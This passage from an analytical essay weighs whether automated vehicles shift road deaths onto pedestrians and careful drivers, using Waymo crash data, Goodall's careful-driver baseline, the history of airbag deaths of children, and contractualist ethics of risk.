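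The absence of deaths is equally weak evidence that the danger has not risen. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers at the national rate would kill about 0.6 pedestrians. A fleet three times as deadly to pedestrians as human drivers, like the one in Koopman's example, would still have about a one-in-six chance of killing none. Koopman estimated that a clear comparison of deaths would take around 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

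### Whether a transfer has happened so far

Until there are enough miles to compare deaths, injuries are the best guide, and Waymo's are evidence against a transfer of harm to people outside vehicles. Crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up about 13 percent of Waymo's injury crashes (24 of 183), compared with about 20 percent of those expected from human drivers (201 of 1,024). Both the number and the share were lower than expected, whereas a fleet like system B in the earlier example would have raised both.

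Deaths could still follow a different pattern from injuries. A fleet might avoid hundreds of minor collisions but, once in many millions of miles, fail to detect someone while travelling at full speed. The 95 percent drop in serious-injury crashes makes this less likely, but that figure rests on about three crashes, which are too few to divide by type of victim or to show whether children or people with darker skin have benefited as much as everyone else.

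Extra traffic could also undo some of the gain. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by more than 80 percent to cause a net rise in crashes, and calls that unrealistic. The threshold is actually higher, because with 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, the taxis would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced before injury crashes rose, and about 13 times those miles before pedestrian injuries rose. A moderate increase in travel would therefore not put pedestrians in more danger, provided that the taxis replace human driving and don't mainly draw people off buses and trains.

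None of this applies to the other companies. Joseph Young of IIHS told Zipper that there isn't enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's driverless services to draw conclusions. If one of these fleets were hitting more pedestrians per mile than human drivers, the public crash reports would list the collisions, but no outsider could tell that the rate was higher.

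## Safer than which driver: what careful people gain or lose

Waymo describes its taxis as more than ten times safer than "the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). That average is everyone's crashes, including those of drunk drivers and people texting, divided by everyone's miles. Goodall points out that an automated vehicle that only matched this average would drive as safely as someone between drunk and sober. A man who often drives home drunk would be much safer in such a vehicle, but a sober, attentive woman would be in more danger than when she drove herself. Total deaths could fall a little while some of the risk moved from him to her.

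### Goodall's model driver

Goodall wanted to estimate how often people crash during what he calls model driving, when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious. He couldn't do this from police records, because they leave out driving that ends without a crash. So he used SHRP 2, an American study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers on video over three years and 30 million miles. Analysts noted what the driver was doing in 905 crashes and in 19,732 short stretches of ordinary driving.

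Model driving accounted for 12.3 percent of the crashes. Goodall worked out its share of ordinary driving from the figures for distraction, which was present in 68.3 percent of crashes and 51.93 percent of ordinary driving, and which doubled the crash rate compared with model driving. If b is the share of ordinary driving that was model driving, then:

(0.683 / 0.5193) / (0.123 / b) = 2

This gives b = 0.187, so model driving made up 18.7 percent of the driving but only 12.3 percent of the crashes. The crash rate for all driving was therefore about 1.5 times the model rate. All driving produced 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles, so model driving produced about 1,347, a third fewer.

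Nearly all of the difference comes from attention and caution. Excluding only drunk driving lowers the rate from 2,020 to 2,010, while excluding only inattentive driving lowers it to 1,350. (Even model driving isn't the best that people can do. Drivers with a child in the back seat had 673 crashes per 100 million miles.)

### Why the gap is probably wider for deaths

These numbers make drunk driving look less important than it is, because they include low-speed bumps that damaged nothing. Crashes serious enough for a police report happen at only about a tenth of that rate. Goodall applies the same one-third reduction to deaths, which probably understates the gap, because alcohol plays a much larger part in fatal crashes than in minor ones.

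IIHS's *Alcohol-detection systems could prevent more than a fourth of U.S. road fatalities* (2020) reports Charles Farmer's estimate that 9,409 lives a year would have been saved between 2015 and 2018, about a quarter of all road deaths, if no driver had had a blood alcohol concentration over .08. Farmer allowed for crashes that would have happened even with sober drivers. IIHS (2024) raised the figure to 10,158 using data for 2018 to 2021. Ending drunk driving would prevent about half a percent of all crashes but a quarter of deaths. At a concentration of .09, a driver aged 35 or over is 16 times as likely to die in a crash as a sober driver of the same age, and a driver aged 16 to 21 is 60 times as likely.

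This allows a rough estimate of the model driver's fatal crash rate. According to NHTSA, 20 percent of drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 were drunk. If their risk was at least 16 times that of sober drivers, they did less than 2 percent of the driving. Sober drivers' fatal crash rate was then nearly 20 percent below the average. In Goodall's figures, model drivers crash a third less often than sober drivers in general. If that also holds for fatal crashes, the model driver's rate is about 0.8 × 0.67, or 54 percent of the average.

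The second step is a guess. The true gap could be wider, because careful drivers don't speed and speed makes crashes deadlier. It could also be narrower, if distraction mostly causes minor crashes. If a model driver's risk is 54 percent of the average, a vehicle ten times safer than average would be about five times safer than a model driver. A vehicle 30 percent safer than average would be about 30 percent more dangerous than a model driver.

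### How careful riders can lose under system A

In the invented example of system A, 50 occupants die, down from 75 (40 culpable drivers and 35 other occupants). Suppose careful people do 90 percent of the riding and an automated vehicle is equally safe for everyone who rides in it. Then about 45 careful people die, up from 35, and five former reckless drivers die, down from 40. The risk to careful people rises by 29 percent because they now have the same driver as everyone else.

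Let f be the share of today's occupant deaths that are of careful people, s the share of riding that careful people do, and q the fraction by which automation cuts occupant deaths. For each occupant who dies now, f careful people die before the change and s(1 − q) die after it. Careful riders therefore gain when:

q > 1 − f/s

In the example, f is 35/75 and s is 0.9, so occupant deaths would have to fall by more than 48 percent, to below 39, for careful riders to gain. System A cuts them by 33 percent. If pedestrian and cyclist deaths stayed at 20, total deaths would have to fall by about 41 percent, compared with 30 percent under System A.

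How much safer automated vehicles must be before careful people gain depends on who counts as reckless. Drunk drivers made up about 24 percent of the Americans who died in or on vehicles in 2024, and they probably did no more than 2 percent of the driving. If only drunk drivers count as reckless, everyone else gains as a group once occupant deaths fall by more than about 22 percent. The 10 percent improvement that Kalra and Groves popularised would not be enough. For someone who always drove like Goodall's model driver to gain, the vehicle would have to be about 46 percent safer than average.

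Hardly anyone always drives that way. Less than a fifth of the driving in SHRP 2 met the standard, and a person who drives carefully to work may drive home tired. People also overrate their own driving. In a survey by the psychologist Michael Nees, cited by Goodall, 81 percent of 504 people thought they drove more safely than the median driver. Many people who expect to lose by switching would therefore gain.

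### Switching, staying at the wheel and walking

A careful driver deciding whether to switch should compare the automated vehicle with her own driving in the car she would otherwise use. Koopman (2023) suggests a comparison with an unimpaired, undistracted driver in a new car. The car matters because of what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. They imagine automated vehicles with a death rate 10 percent below the human one, entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. In this example, the computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. A careful driver who can afford a new car would then be safest driving it herself with the emergency braking on.

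Some evidence of this problem comes from supervised driver assistance. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall in which early users of one such system had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than with it off, after adjustments. That doesn't show that driverless vehicles have the same problem, but it shows why a comparison with the average car can mislead a buyer. Someone who switches also gets benefits such as free time and a safe way home when she is tired, and she may reasonably accept a slightly higher risk for them if she knows about it.

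Suppose a careful driver keeps driving herself. Her skill still protects her, but the vehicles around her change. She becomes safer if drunk drivers switch to automated vehicles, but less safe if her careful neighbours switch to a system that drives worse than they did.

Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Society licenses 18-year-olds to drive, but today they are a small minority of drivers, they improve within a few years, and older drivers often compensate for their mistakes. A whole fleet that drove like them could make the roads much more dangerous. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) rates a 60-year-old driver as about 3.5 times better than a 16-year-old.

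A pedestrian has no say in who switches to automated driving, and if she never rides, she gets none of the convenience. Any vehicle that passes her puts her at risk, including those with drunk drivers. The right baseline for her is therefore the average of the driving that automation replaces on the streets where she walks. Under system A she gains, even though careful riders lose.

### Who switches first

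The table shows how deaths inside vehicles change if only some people switch, rather than everyone at once as in the example so far. It assumes that the 35 other occupants all travel with careful drivers, and that a person's risk depends only on who is driving their own vehicle.

| Who switches to system A | Careful people who die | Reckless drivers who die | All occupants who die |
|---|---|---|---|
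| Nobody | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Only reckless drivers | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Only careful people | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Everyone | 45 | 5 | 50 |

In every row, the vehicles are a third safer than the average driver. But if only careful people switch, ten more occupants die than before. The best result comes when only reckless drivers switch, and it would be even better on real roads, where reckless drivers also kill people in other cars.

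The economist John Quiggin (2018) proposed something close to this in *Bad drivers should have their cars driven by robots (now with link)*. He starts from the rule of thumb that 20 percent of drivers cause 80 percent of crashes, applies it again to the remaining drivers, and concludes that 4 percent of drivers cause 96 percent of crashes. The correct figure is 36 percent of drivers, because a fifth of the remaining 80 percent adds 16 percent to the original 20. One commenter instead applied the rule within the worst fifth and found that 4 percent of drivers would cause 64 percent of crashes. Another doubted that the rule can be applied repeatedly at all.

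Quiggin accepts that good drivers may be at least as safe as automated cars, and proposes putting people with bad driving records in automated cars before they kill someone. This proposal doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It would avoid transferring deaths onto careful riders, provided that driving records identify the dangerous drivers.

Past convictions identify only some dangerous drivers. NHTSA found that 6 percent of drunk drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 had a drink-driving conviction from the previous five years, compared with 2 percent of drivers with no alcohol in their blood. For speeding convictions, the figures were 20 and 16 percent. According to Farmer's study, alcohol detectors that stopped drunk people from driving would save at most 837 lives a year if the law required them only for drivers with a recent drink-driving conviction, less than a tenth of what they could save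 in every car. Automating those drivers' cars would also prevent some of their sober crashes, but most future drunk drivers would still be driving themselves.

Quiggin's commenters also asked who would pay for the cars, and how the plan differs from taking away bad drivers' licences and making them use buses and taxis. One difference is that an automated car would let them keep travelling where there are no buses. That might make a driving ban easier to obey, though automated cars would be an expensive way to enforce it.

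Automated taxis may do nearly the opposite of what Quiggin wanted, because they would replace people who drive for a living. If truck drivers are representative, professional drivers are less likely to be drunk. In 2024, 4 percent of large-truck drivers in fatal crashes were drunk, compared with 25 percent of car drivers. Farmer estimated that alcohol detectors in commercial, government and rental vehicles alone would save at most 348 lives a year. A company that automated such vehicles would have to achieve most of its safety improvement by means other than eliminating drunk driving.

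A fair baseline for professional drivers is hard to build. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises one estimate for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco because its researchers had a high-confidence crash rate for a small area but used a different, higher rate for the whole city. Overestimating the human crash rate makes driverless taxis look safer than they are by comparison.

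Bus passengers who switch to automated taxis could face a higher risk of death. In Goodall's figures, 0.015 bus occupants died per 100 million person-miles, compared with 0.28 car occupants. An automated car that was 80 percent safer than an ordinary one would have a rate of 0.057, nearly four times that of the bus. Customers who would otherwise have driven home drunk become much safer. The overall effect depends on how many passengers of each kind the taxis attract, which companies could estimate by asking passengers how they would otherwise have travelled.

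### Whether the baseline should leave out impaired drivers

Most published comparisons, like Waymo's, include impaired drivers among the human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, explain that comparing a fleet with all current drivers shows how the fleet changes the present number of crashes. Careful people can't learn from this comparison whether they would gain by switching.

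Waymo's researchers accept part of this criticism. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023) says that a crash rate below that of the general population, which includes drunk, distracted and drowsy drivers, does not by itself show that a system is free of unreasonable risk. In simulated crashes, the company also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human whose eyes are always on the hazard. Waymo (2022) says this driver "simply does not exist in the human population", since everyone looks away sometimes.

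That is a demanding test of reactions, but it covers only what happens once another road user has created the danger. It doesn't measure how often careful people start crashes, or how often they prevent emergencies by slowing down early. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) makes this last point about the Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica. The taxi may have braked faster than a person could, but a careful driver would have slowed down before any child ran out, because there were double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children on the pavements.

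Scanlon and colleagues (2026) write that an automated system should do at least as well as an unimpaired driver, and they cite Goodall's model driver as one way to measure this. But they treat such baselines as secondary to comparison with the drivers now on the road.

One reason to exclude drunk drivers from the comparison is that society already forbids drunk driving and could reduce it by other means. If alcohol detectors in ordinary cars could prevent a quarter of road deaths, it seems too generous to credit automation with saving all of those lives. Excluding drunk drivers would also stop a company from using their crashes to offset bad driving by its own software. Koopman and Widen regard the exclusion as a policy decision to make the unimpaired driver the standard.

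However, drunk drivers are killing people now. Farmer calculated that even if every new car had come with an alcohol detector from 2020, the detectors would have taken 12 years to save 4,596 lives a year, less than half their potential. A stricter baseline could therefore delay an automated system that would save lives in the meantime. Changing Lanes describes this delay as the hardest objection to dismiss, but argues that the same reasoning would justify any system that was safer than average, however it behaved around children.

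An unimpaired baseline is also difficult to measure, because it requires knowing how many miles people drive sober and how many crashes they have while sober. A baseline for attentive drivers is even harder to measure, because crash records capture distraction poorly. Goodall's solution depends on a study that finished collecting data in 2015, and drivers may use their phones differently now.

Regulators and companies can use different baselines for different questions. To predict total deaths or the danger to pedestrians, they need the mix of drivers that automation will replace. To advise a careful person who is thinking of switching, they need the crash rate for sober, attentive people in similar cars. A fleet like Waymo's, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average, compares well with both groups, since it would still have about 73 percent fewer than careful drivers if their rate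 were a third below average. A system only 20 or 30 percent safer than average could be more dangerous than a careful driver, and its maker would have an obvious reason to advertise the comparison with the average driver.

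## Whether a lower risk for each person justifies the new deaths

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin take Lin's worry about new victims seriously because they think a democratic state may not sacrifice one person's right to life for the benefit of others, however many. In their view, a lower death toll would not excuse automation if it sacrificed a few people to save many, but they argue that it need not sacrifice anyone.

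### Judging the decision before anyone knows who will die

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin imagine a man who has to travel from Egypt to South Africa. A well-informed friend tells him that flying is much safer than going by boat, so he flies, and the plane crashes. A colleague who took the boat arrives safely. The friend's advice was still in the man's interest, because that depends on the chances when he decided, not on the outcome.

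They judge road policy the same way, by each person's prior risk, which is the chance of being harmed before anyone knows who the victims will be. When Lin wrote, about 32,000 of roughly 316 million Americans died on the roads each year, or one in 10,000. If automation halved the deaths and spread the benefit evenly, everyone's yearly risk would drop to one in 20,000, including that of the 4,000 people who would die only because of automation. None of them could have known this beforehand, and each would have had good reason to prefer the safer system.

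Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin see no difference on this point between automated vehicles and established safety features such as seat belts. A glued-in windscreen may delay rescuers long enough for an injured driver to bleed to death, but having one was still in her interest.

The argument has a condition, which is that no identifiable group's risk may rise. Let pᵢ be person i's yearly chance of dying on the roads under human driving and qᵢ the same person's chance under automation. Expected deaths are the sums of these chances, so total deaths can be expected to fall if:

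Σqᵢ < Σpᵢ

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument requires that nobody's risk rise, meaning that qᵢ is no greater than pᵢ for every person. This condition is much stricter than a fall in total deaths, which could happen even if pedestrians or careful riders faced a higher risk.

They write that a rise in one group's risk could pose "a major ethical problem", but they don't say whether it would rule automation out. Taken literally, the condition would rule out many things, including a bypass that takes lorries out of a town and past one farmhouse. The bypass makes the farmer's family less safe, but few people would think that alone is enough reason not to build it.

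### How airbags killed children

American airbags of the 1990s are a harder test of the argument than seat belts, because they did raise the risk to an identifiable group. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) attributes this risk to the force with which the bags inflated. An airbag has to fill in less than 50 milliseconds, before the person in the seat starts to move forward. In the early 1980s fewer than 15 percent of people wore seat belts, so the federal standard included a 30 mph crash test with unbelted dummies, and some manufacturers built very forceful bags to pass it. These bags could kill anyone within two or three inches, even in a minor crash. A baby in a rear-facing seat was always that close, an unbelted child slid forward when the driver braked, and short drivers often sat close to the wheel.

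By mid-November 1996, according to NHTSA's *The Safety Problem*, airbags had saved about 1,664 people and killed 51. The dead were 31 children, 19 drivers and a 98-year-old passenger. Ten of the drivers were women no taller than 5 ft 2 in. NHTSA also projected that if every car and light truck had airbags of the same design and nobody changed their habits, driver airbags would save 2,302 people a year, after subtracting any drivers they killed. Passenger airbags would save 714 people aged 13 or over each year and kill 128 children.

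On the passenger side, that is between five and six lives saved for each child killed. Lin's exchange of 20,000 people saved for 4,000 new victims is five to one. NHTSA therefore faced a very similar exchange, except that it knew which group the new victims would come from.

The table gives Kahane's count of deaths in frontal crashes between 1990 and 2003, in seats with the original airbag design. The third column shows how many people the airbag killed in crashes they would otherwise have survived.

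| Front-seat occupant | Deaths in frontal crashes | Killed by the airbag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies under 1 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Children aged 1 to 5 | 158 | 80 | 51% |
| Children aged 6 to 10 | 117 | 37 | 32% |
| Children aged 11 and 12 | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| Passengers aged 13 and over | 3,899 | 9 | 0.2% |
| All drivers | 29,361 | 78 | 0.3% |
| Unbelted women drivers aged 70 and over, under 5 ft 3 in | 180 | 7 | 4% |

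Airbags killed 146 of the 351 children in the table. To make up for this, they would have had to save 146 others, or 42 percent of the children who would have died without them. That was unlikely, since *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (Kahane 1996) found that they prevented only about 27 percent of deaths among older passengers in head-on impacts. Crash data confirmed that airbags raised the overall risk of death for children up to about age ten.

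The evidence about short adults is much weaker. For the group in the last row, airbags needed to prevent only about 4 percent of deaths to break even. They may not have done so, since Kahane's 1996 study suggested that drivers over 70 got little or no benefit. But *Differences in the effectiveness of frontal air bags by body size* (Newgard and McConnell, 2008) still described the evidence of a special danger to small adults as lacking. Airbags certainly killed some short women who would have lived without them. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition concerns the group, and those deaths don't establish that short women as a group were worse off.

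### What the regulators did about it

NHTSA kept airbags because they saved adults, but tried to prevent them from killing children. It had warned parents in 1991 not to put rear-facing seats in front of an airbag, and in October 1995 it began a campaign to get all children into the back seat. In March 1997 it relaxed the crash test so that manufacturers could fit less forceful airbags. From January 1998 it let people in four risk groups have a switch fitted to turn the airbag off. These groups included people with certain medical conditions and people who had to sit within 10 inches of the steering wheel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Bag Deactivation OK Is Unlikely to Deflate Critics*.

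According to NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997), the switches were meant to preserve the benefits of airbags while reducing the risk to "identifiable groups of people", which is almost Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) then required future airbags to be less dangerous, particularly to small women and young children.

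Weakening the airbags could have transferred deaths from children to unbelted adults. NHTSA thought that deaths among unbelted adults might rise by as much as 16 percent, because a softer bag might not stop them, but it went ahead. An unbelted adult could avoid most of the extra danger by buckling up, which a baby can't do. After the change, the risk of death in frontal crashes was 5 percent higher for unbelted drivers and 7 percent lower for unbelted passengers, and both changes could easily be due to chance. For children in the front seat, the risk fell by 45 percent.

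NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) recorded 296 people killed by airbags as of January 2009, 191 of them children. Airbags had saved about 28,244 people by then. Only one of the confirmed deaths occurred in 2008.

So regulators treated the higher risk to children as a defect to fix, and in the meantime they kept the technology, which saved far more people than it killed. Automated vehicles might deserve the same treatment, but pedestrians have fewer ways to protect themselves. Parents could move their children to the back seat, and many did. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* reports that in three states the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001.

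It also matters whether the deaths were avoidable. In *Statement on NHTSA's AirBag Rule*, Claybrook (1997) blamed the deaths on manufacturers who had chosen seriously flawed designs. Claybrook was president of Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported airbags. If better designs were available at the time, nobody had to choose between the children and the adults. A company whose vehicles put cyclists at higher risk should have to show that it could not have avoided this before citing the lives it saves elsewhere.

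### Prior chances or the harm that actually happens

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's reply is part of a wider dispute among contractualists, philosophers who hold that a policy is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles behind it. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, so many small benefits can't add up to outweigh one person's death. They disagree about whether a person's complaint depends on the chances she faced or on what happened to her.

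Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges a policy by each person's chances beforehand, a view known as ex ante contractualism. Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. A parent thinking only of her own child could reasonably choose the second vaccine, although about 1,000 children will die. Frick considers that choice permissible as long as nobody can tell in advance which children will die. If doctors knew, those children would have no chance of surviving with the second vaccine, and their complaint against it would be decisive.

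Opponents of the prior-chances view judge by the complaint of the person actually harmed. Some children will almost certainly die, and not knowing which ones doesn't make that less certain. A child who dies loses far more than a child left with a limp. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Korbinian Rüger argues that the prior-chances view has consequences that most people who reject consequentialism would find very hard to accept.

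Philosophers often discuss a lottery in which the loser has to undergo a fatal medical experiment that will save many lives. The lottery raises everyone's chance of survival, but seizing the loser would be monstrous. Frick argues that each stage of a policy has to be justifiable by itself. When the doctors seize the loser, they harm a known person who has no chance left.

Frick's answer implies that approving a fleet of automated vehicles may be fair to everybody as long as no one can tell whom it will hit. But if the company later learns that its software often fails to detect people in wheelchairs, the old approval no longer justifies running the fleet unchanged, because the company now knows whom it is endangering.

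The actual-harm view seems to have the opposite problem of forbidding too much. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the view but acknowledges this problem. Almost any large building project will eventually kill a worker, and no single person's use of the building is worth a life.

This dispute matters less for automation than it might seem, because automation also saves lives. Someone who dies under automation can complain of losing her life, but someone who would have died under human driving has an equally strong complaint against keeping it. T. M. Scanlon, who developed this form of contractualism, allows the number of people on each side to break such ties, so even the actual-harm view could justify saving 20,000 people even though 4,000 others would die.

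The two views lead to different conclusions when the benefit is convenience. Suppose a fleet killed 100 more Americans a year and saved nobody, but gave tens of millions of commuters an hour a day to read. The added risk would be about one in 3 million per person a year. A commuter might gladly accept that risk, but on the actual-harm view, no one's hour of reading could outweigh a death.

The prior-chances view also has trouble explaining compensation, as *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues. On this view, if a fleet made a pedestrian safer, exposing her to it was fair. It is then hard to see why anyone owes her money when one of its cars breaks her back, though most people think somebody does. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) seems largely right to conclude that the view may not provide a complete ethics of risk but does identify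 considerations that any such ethics must take into account.

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, proposes a middle position, in which a death counts for much more as it becomes closer to certain. The US Department of Transportation would spend $9.4 million to prevent one expected death, but paying that sum doesn't entitle anyone to kill someone, and rescuers don't use it to limit what they spend on trapped miners. Goodall's weighting would matter a great deal when a vehicle is about to hit someone. It would hardly affect the decision to approve a fleet, because even if the risk to pedestrians tripled, an average American's yearly chance of being killed as a pedestrian would still be only about one in 16,000.

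### Whose risk falls depends on how we describe them

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, like Frick, rely on the claim that a change lowers each person's risk. The philosopher Anna Mahtani has pointed out that whether this is true can depend on how we describe the people.

Suppose human drivers would kill two of a town's 1,000 pedestrians over the next ten years, and all are equally at risk. A driverless fleet would kill only one, a resident whose unusual way of walking its software can't recognise. Because nobody knows who that is, the risk to any named resident, say Maria, falls from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. But the risk to the resident whose walk the software can't recognise rises to near certainty. Maria may be that resident. If she is, her risk has fallen under one description and risen enormously under another.

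If a policy had to lower the risk under every true description of a person, no policy could pass. "The next person whom a driverless taxi will kill" is certain to die under any policy that leads to even one such death. So only some descriptions can count, and it isn't obvious why names should be special.

One could count only descriptions that people can apply before a crash, such as "wheelchair user" or "child under ten". That fits the airbag case well. But a company could then benefit from ignorance, because if it never tests its software on wheelchair users, it has no evidence that their risk has gone up.

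*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests avoiding this problem by weighing complaints according to objective risk rather than what people know. If the software is bound to miss people who walk a certain way, the one resident who walks that way is in great danger from the first day, whatever anybody believes. Regulators can't act on facts that nobody has, but they can require a company to look for groups in such danger before it claims that everyone will be safer.

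### A pedestrian who never rides in a car

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. The right needs exceptions, since almost everything we do puts somebody at some risk. In 2003 he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Two commuters who pass each other every morning easily satisfy this condition, because each bears the risk of the other's driving and gets to drive in return.

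Suppose an 80-year-old woman walks everywhere and never rides in a car. If automation makes her safer, as in the invented system A, it probably passes Hansson's test. System B, in which pedestrian and cyclist deaths rise by 40 percent, looks unfair to her because she bears part of the added risk while the new benefits, safer and easier travel by car, go to other people. Defenders of system B could reply that she still benefits from traffic, which brings her food and would bring her an ambulance, but she gets those things today at a lower risk.

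The answer may depend on why she walks. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin mention that automated vehicles could give elderly and disabled people a means of travel they now lack. Cheap automated taxis might be worth a slightly higher risk to her if she walks only because she can no longer drive, but they are worth nothing to her if she walks because she likes it. Hansson's test is therefore more flexible than a ban on raising anyone's risk, but applying it requires knowing much more about people's lives.

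Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition could also be more demanding. Suppose automation cut the risk to riders by 90 percent and the risk to this woman by 1 percent. The condition would be met, but she could still ask whether the safety gains were divided fairly, especially if slower taxis would protect her better with little inconvenience to the riders. This is a good reason to slow the taxis down, but not to keep human drivers, who are slightly more dangerous to her.

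The legal scholar George Fletcher drew a related distinction in 1972 between reciprocal and one-sided risks. Two careful drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other anything for an ordinary accident. A pilot whose plane falls on a house has exposed the people inside to a danger they did not pose to the pilot, and should pay even if the pilot did nothing wrong.

Cars pose a one-sided risk to pedestrians, who can do little harm to the people inside. An empty driverless taxi is the extreme case because it has no occupants to endanger, whereas a human driver shares some of the danger of driving badly. But human-driven cars pose a one-sided risk too, so Fletcher's distinction between one-sided and mutual risks gives pedestrians little reason to prefer them. Fletcher was explaining who should pay for accidents, not which activities to allow. His distinction supports compensating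 injured pedestrians without requiring proof of negligence, whether a person or a computer was driving.

### Approving a system that kills

Many people think that killing is worse than letting die. They might say that a government does something worse by approving a fleet that will kill 4,000 people than by failing to stop bad drivers from killing 20,000.

This overlooks how much governments already do to make human driving possible. They build the roads, license the drivers and set the speed limits, knowing that tens of thousands of people will die. Drunk drivers and automated taxis both kill people who had no control over the vehicle. The main difference is that the government forbids drunk driving, whereas it would have approved the taxis. If a drunk driver kills a girl, her parents can complain that the state did too little to enforce its own law, while if an automated taxi kills her,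 they can complain that the state declared it fit for the road. The second complaint seems stronger if officials knew about the fault that killed her, but not obviously stronger if they had tested the taxi properly and it was much safer than a human driver.

The distinction between killing people and failing to prevent deaths fits the company better, since its own vehicles hit people. If it stayed out of the market, it would kill nobody and would only fail to prevent other deaths. But an automated trip often replaces a human-driven one, so it removes a danger as well as adding one. If a bus company replaced buses whose brakes fail once in a million stops with buses whose brakes fail once in 10 million, some of the new failures might kill people who would otherwise have lived. It would still be absurd to tell the company to keep the old buses to protect those people.

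However, the bus company is responsible for both fleets, while a taxi company is not responsible for the drunk drivers it replaces. Someone who thinks this matters can give extra weight to the deaths that the new system causes. If each counts w times as much as a death prevented, preventing 20,000 deaths while causing 4,000 is acceptable when w is less than 5, but preventing 32,000 while causing 31,000 is acceptable only when w is less than about 1.03. Choosing w means choosing the ratio for which Lin could find no principle, but the first exchange is much easier to defend even if we don't know w exactly.

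Regulators seemed to feel a special responsibility for the deaths that airbags caused. Ricardo Martinez, the doctor who ran NHTSA at the time, recalled that his priority "was to do no harm". In 1998, the worst year, airbags killed 32 children. By comparison, crashes of all kinds killed about 2,200 Americans under 16 in 2006. The airbag deaths led to a national campaign and a redesign of almost every new car's airbags within about two years. This response is weak evidence that such deaths are worse than other crash deaths, because they were also unusually easy to prevent.

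### Whether human drivers are the ones who wrong others

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard think that selling automated vehicles is unethical as long as human drivers are safer. But they argue that once automated vehicles are less dangerous to third parties, anyone who insists on driving exposes other people to an avoidable risk. A human driver will then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", they say, and the law should eventually forbid human driving on public roads.

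In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey argue that drunk driving is wrong because people must not put others at a significantly higher risk of death when they could achieve the same end with little extra burden on themselves. We expect a drunk man not to drive, even though he then has to wait or find a lift. Taking an automated car would be even less trouble, if it cost about the same and was just as useful. They would count even a 5 or 10 percent higher risk as significant. They don't accept the pleasure of driving as an excuse, because people can drive on racetracks.

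If they are right, the fact that human driving came first does not justify continuing it. The new victims Lin describes would have a complaint against automation, but the people human drivers go on killing would also have a complaint, against drivers who had a safer alternative.

The same principle can count against automated vehicles. Under system B, the people riding in them put pedestrians at needless risk. The principle also has to be applied to each driver separately, so the drunk man would have to switch long before a sober, attentive woman did. She has no duty to give up driving if she endangers pedestrians less than the fleet does, and Bhargava and Berkey recognise no such duty if the automated car would be more dangerous for her than driving herself.

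Sparrow and Howard admit that a vehicle safer than the average driver could still be more dangerous than most drivers. They think governments should accept this as a matter of public health, since waiting would risk many lives to protect a few, and they expect the problem to disappear quickly as the technology improves. Until then, they accept what Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition was meant to rule out.

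### The analogy with compulsory vaccination

Bhargava and Berkey also defend an eventual ban on the sale of new human-driven cars for public roads by comparing it with compulsory vaccination. A vaccinated person protects her neighbours as well as herself, and the protection works best when nearly everyone takes part. They expect the same of automated vehicles because the vehicles can coordinate with one another. They cite an estimate that automated vehicles would save 1,100 American lives a year at 10 percent of traffic, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent. On those figures, each additional percentage point would save about 110 lives a year up to 10 percent, and about 300 between 50 and 90 percent.

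Vaccination can also involve a transfer of deaths. A vaccine may save thousands of people while its side effects kill a few who would never have caught the disease. Most people accept this because the vaccine lowers the risk for nearly everyone who takes it, and doctors withhold it from people they know it would endanger, such as those with a severe allergy. The airbag switches similarly helped protect people whom airbags were known to endanger.

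Bhargava and Berkey think the case for automated vehicles is stronger than the case for vaccines in two respects. Automated vehicles don't require anyone to accept an injection, and they only reduce a risk that people already face, whereas a vaccine adds a new one. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful, because mistakes peculiar to computers, such as driving into flood water, are a new risk in much the same way as a vaccine's side effects.

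A more important difference is that a vaccine's side effects normally affect the person it protects, while an automated vehicle may hit somebody who has never used one. The oral polio vaccine is a closer comparison. It contains a weakened live virus that can spread from person to person and, very rarely, paralyse someone who never took the vaccine. While polio was common, the vaccine still made these people safer, because it prevented outbreaks that were a much greater risk to them. The United States stopped using it in 2000. By then, polio had long since stopped spreading there and an injected vaccine without this danger was available, so people who never took the oral vaccine no longer gained enough from it to justify even a tiny risk.

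## Whether a reckless driver's death counts for less than a bystander's

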